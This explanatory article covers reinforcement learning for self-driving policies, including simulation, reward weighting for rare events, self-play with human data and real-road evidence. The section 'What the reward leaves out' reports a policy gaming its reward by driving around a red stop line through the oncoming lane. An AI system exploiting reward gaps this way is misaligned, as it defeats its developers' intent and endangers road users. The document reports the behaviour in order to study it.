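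Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains why the company tests and trains in closed-loop simulation, with the example of a rare event, a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a freeway. In a replay, the surrounding traffic does not react to what the autonomous car does. Closed-loop simulation includes those reactions, so engineers can see the effects of braking or swerving, and a policy can learn from them through reinforcement learning.

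Waymo also uses an AI critic to look for bad driving, such as abrupt braking and traffic violations, on the road and in simulation. This critic reviews driving, unlike the critic in PPO, which predicts reward. A separate system in the car checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo gives no figures for how much reinforcement learning contributes.

### Reward is an average too

Reinforcement learning can still neglect rare situations, because J(π) is an average over simulated drives. Suppose that a bold policy collides in 20% of rare trips and a careful one in 5%. A collision costs 1 point, and the careful policy loses 0.001 points in each common trip by braking more than it needs to. If 0.03% of trips are rare, the expected losses are:

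Bold: 0.0003 × 0.20 = 0.00006

Careful: 0.0003 × 0.05 + 0.9997 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00101

Training selects the bold policy, much as the imitation loss would. If the simulator makes 10% of trips rare, the bold policy's loss is 0.02 and the careful policy's is about 0.006, so training selects the careful one. Raising the penalty for a collision above about 22 points would also make training select the careful policy. The developer still has to choose the weights, but can create as many different rare trips as the simulator allows.

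GIGAFLOW had this imbalance even without recordings. As its policy improved, orderly driving between junctions filled most of the simulated experience. The critic already predicted the outcome of such driving well, so there was little to learn from it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80% of the samples, keeping those with a large positive or negative advantage. This focuses training on less familiar situations, but it can't add any that the simulator doesn't produce. GIGAFLOW represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so its policy has never trained on a flock of birds or a fallen ladder.

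*TerraZero* (2026) widens the range by generating new scenarios on real maps. But adding deliberate disturbances to training may not raise the overall score. In one of *DriveZero*'s self-play experiments, the policy averaged 93.1 on nuPlan without disturbances and 92.3 when training included sudden braking ahead, gaps in its memory and imprecise controls. The benchmark may contain too few such events for this training to improve the score.

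### Do simulated road users behave like people?

A policy that learns to handle simulated drivers may still fail among real ones. *SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its vehicles, but a real pedestrian can stop instantly or step sideways, which a car can't do. *SHRED* trains each type of road user with its own way of moving and its own rewards.

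Copies of one policy can also settle on conventions that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though a human in its place would expect the other car to wait. Hiding the stop line changed who gave way in only one case.

A little human data seems to help a great deal with this. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a policy through self-play with a simple reward, +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They also trained a second policy, τ, by behaviour cloning on a small sample of human driving, and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it:

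L = L_PPO + λ × E[ KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π(· | o) ) ]

L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities for an observation o. This penalty applies in situations that arise in self-play, whereas Lu and colleagues' imitation term covers only recorded ones.

| Human driving used | Method | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
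| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with penalty | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with penalty | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 52 days | Imitation, then practice in simulation | 1.6% | 1.1% |

In these tests, the other road users replay human recordings and can't react, so the results cover only how the car responds to them. Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, although the car left the road more often. Increasing the data to 30 hours brought no clear further gain, with a collision rate of 0.8%. The policy mainly learns from the human examples which of several workable conventions people use, and that apparently takes far fewer examples than learning to drive from them.

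*SPACeR* (2025) also identifies the difference between self-play driving and human driving as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads. It addresses this by using a large model to reward the policy for driving like a human.

### What the reward leaves out

Sisask and colleagues' policy exploited a gap in its reward. The simulator penalised the car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lanes entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car went around the line through the oncoming lane. In most of the others, the car had crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light turned red, which CARLA also penalises.

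The reward didn't include courtesy to pedestrians either. When someone was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of trials. When someone was already walking across, it stopped before the crossing in 14% of trials, drove behind the person in 71%, and drove in front in 15%. All of these responses can avoid a collision, but most people would not want a car to pass close behind them.

Developers can add such behaviour to the reward if they can define it. GIGAFLOW penalises harsh acceleration, and comfort is one of the six scores that DriveZero multiplies together. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian, but they haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car gave way properly at a stop line, so they propose learning that from human driving. A policy trained on recordings of people driving can learn many of these unwritten rules without anyone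 having to list them, but it also learns people's bad habits.

### Evidence from real roads

Xiaomi has used DriveZero's teacher policy to control a small fleet of cars in real traffic. It retrained the policy on its own logs with self-play, and added errors from the cars' perception systems so that the policy would not depend on exact positions. The company describes a demonstration on a crowded city road, which shows that such a policy can operate a car. It gives no distance, collision rate or number of human interventions, so the demonstration doesn't show how safely the policy drives.

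GIGAFLOW's results come entirely from simulation, and its developers say that claims about real driving must wait until someone transfers such policies to real vehicles. Sisask and colleagues think their own policies fail too often for the streets of Tartu.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, a situation that arises once every 100,000 miles would have come up about 2,000 times, which is enough to measure how often the cars handle it badly. But Waymo's system also relies on imitation, detailed maps, lidar, radar and the separate check on planned paths, and the company has changed it over the years. Its safety record therefore can't show how much reinforcement learning contributes. A direct test would compare how two versions of the same system, one trained with the reinforcement learning stage and one without, handle each kind of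 rare situation on the road.
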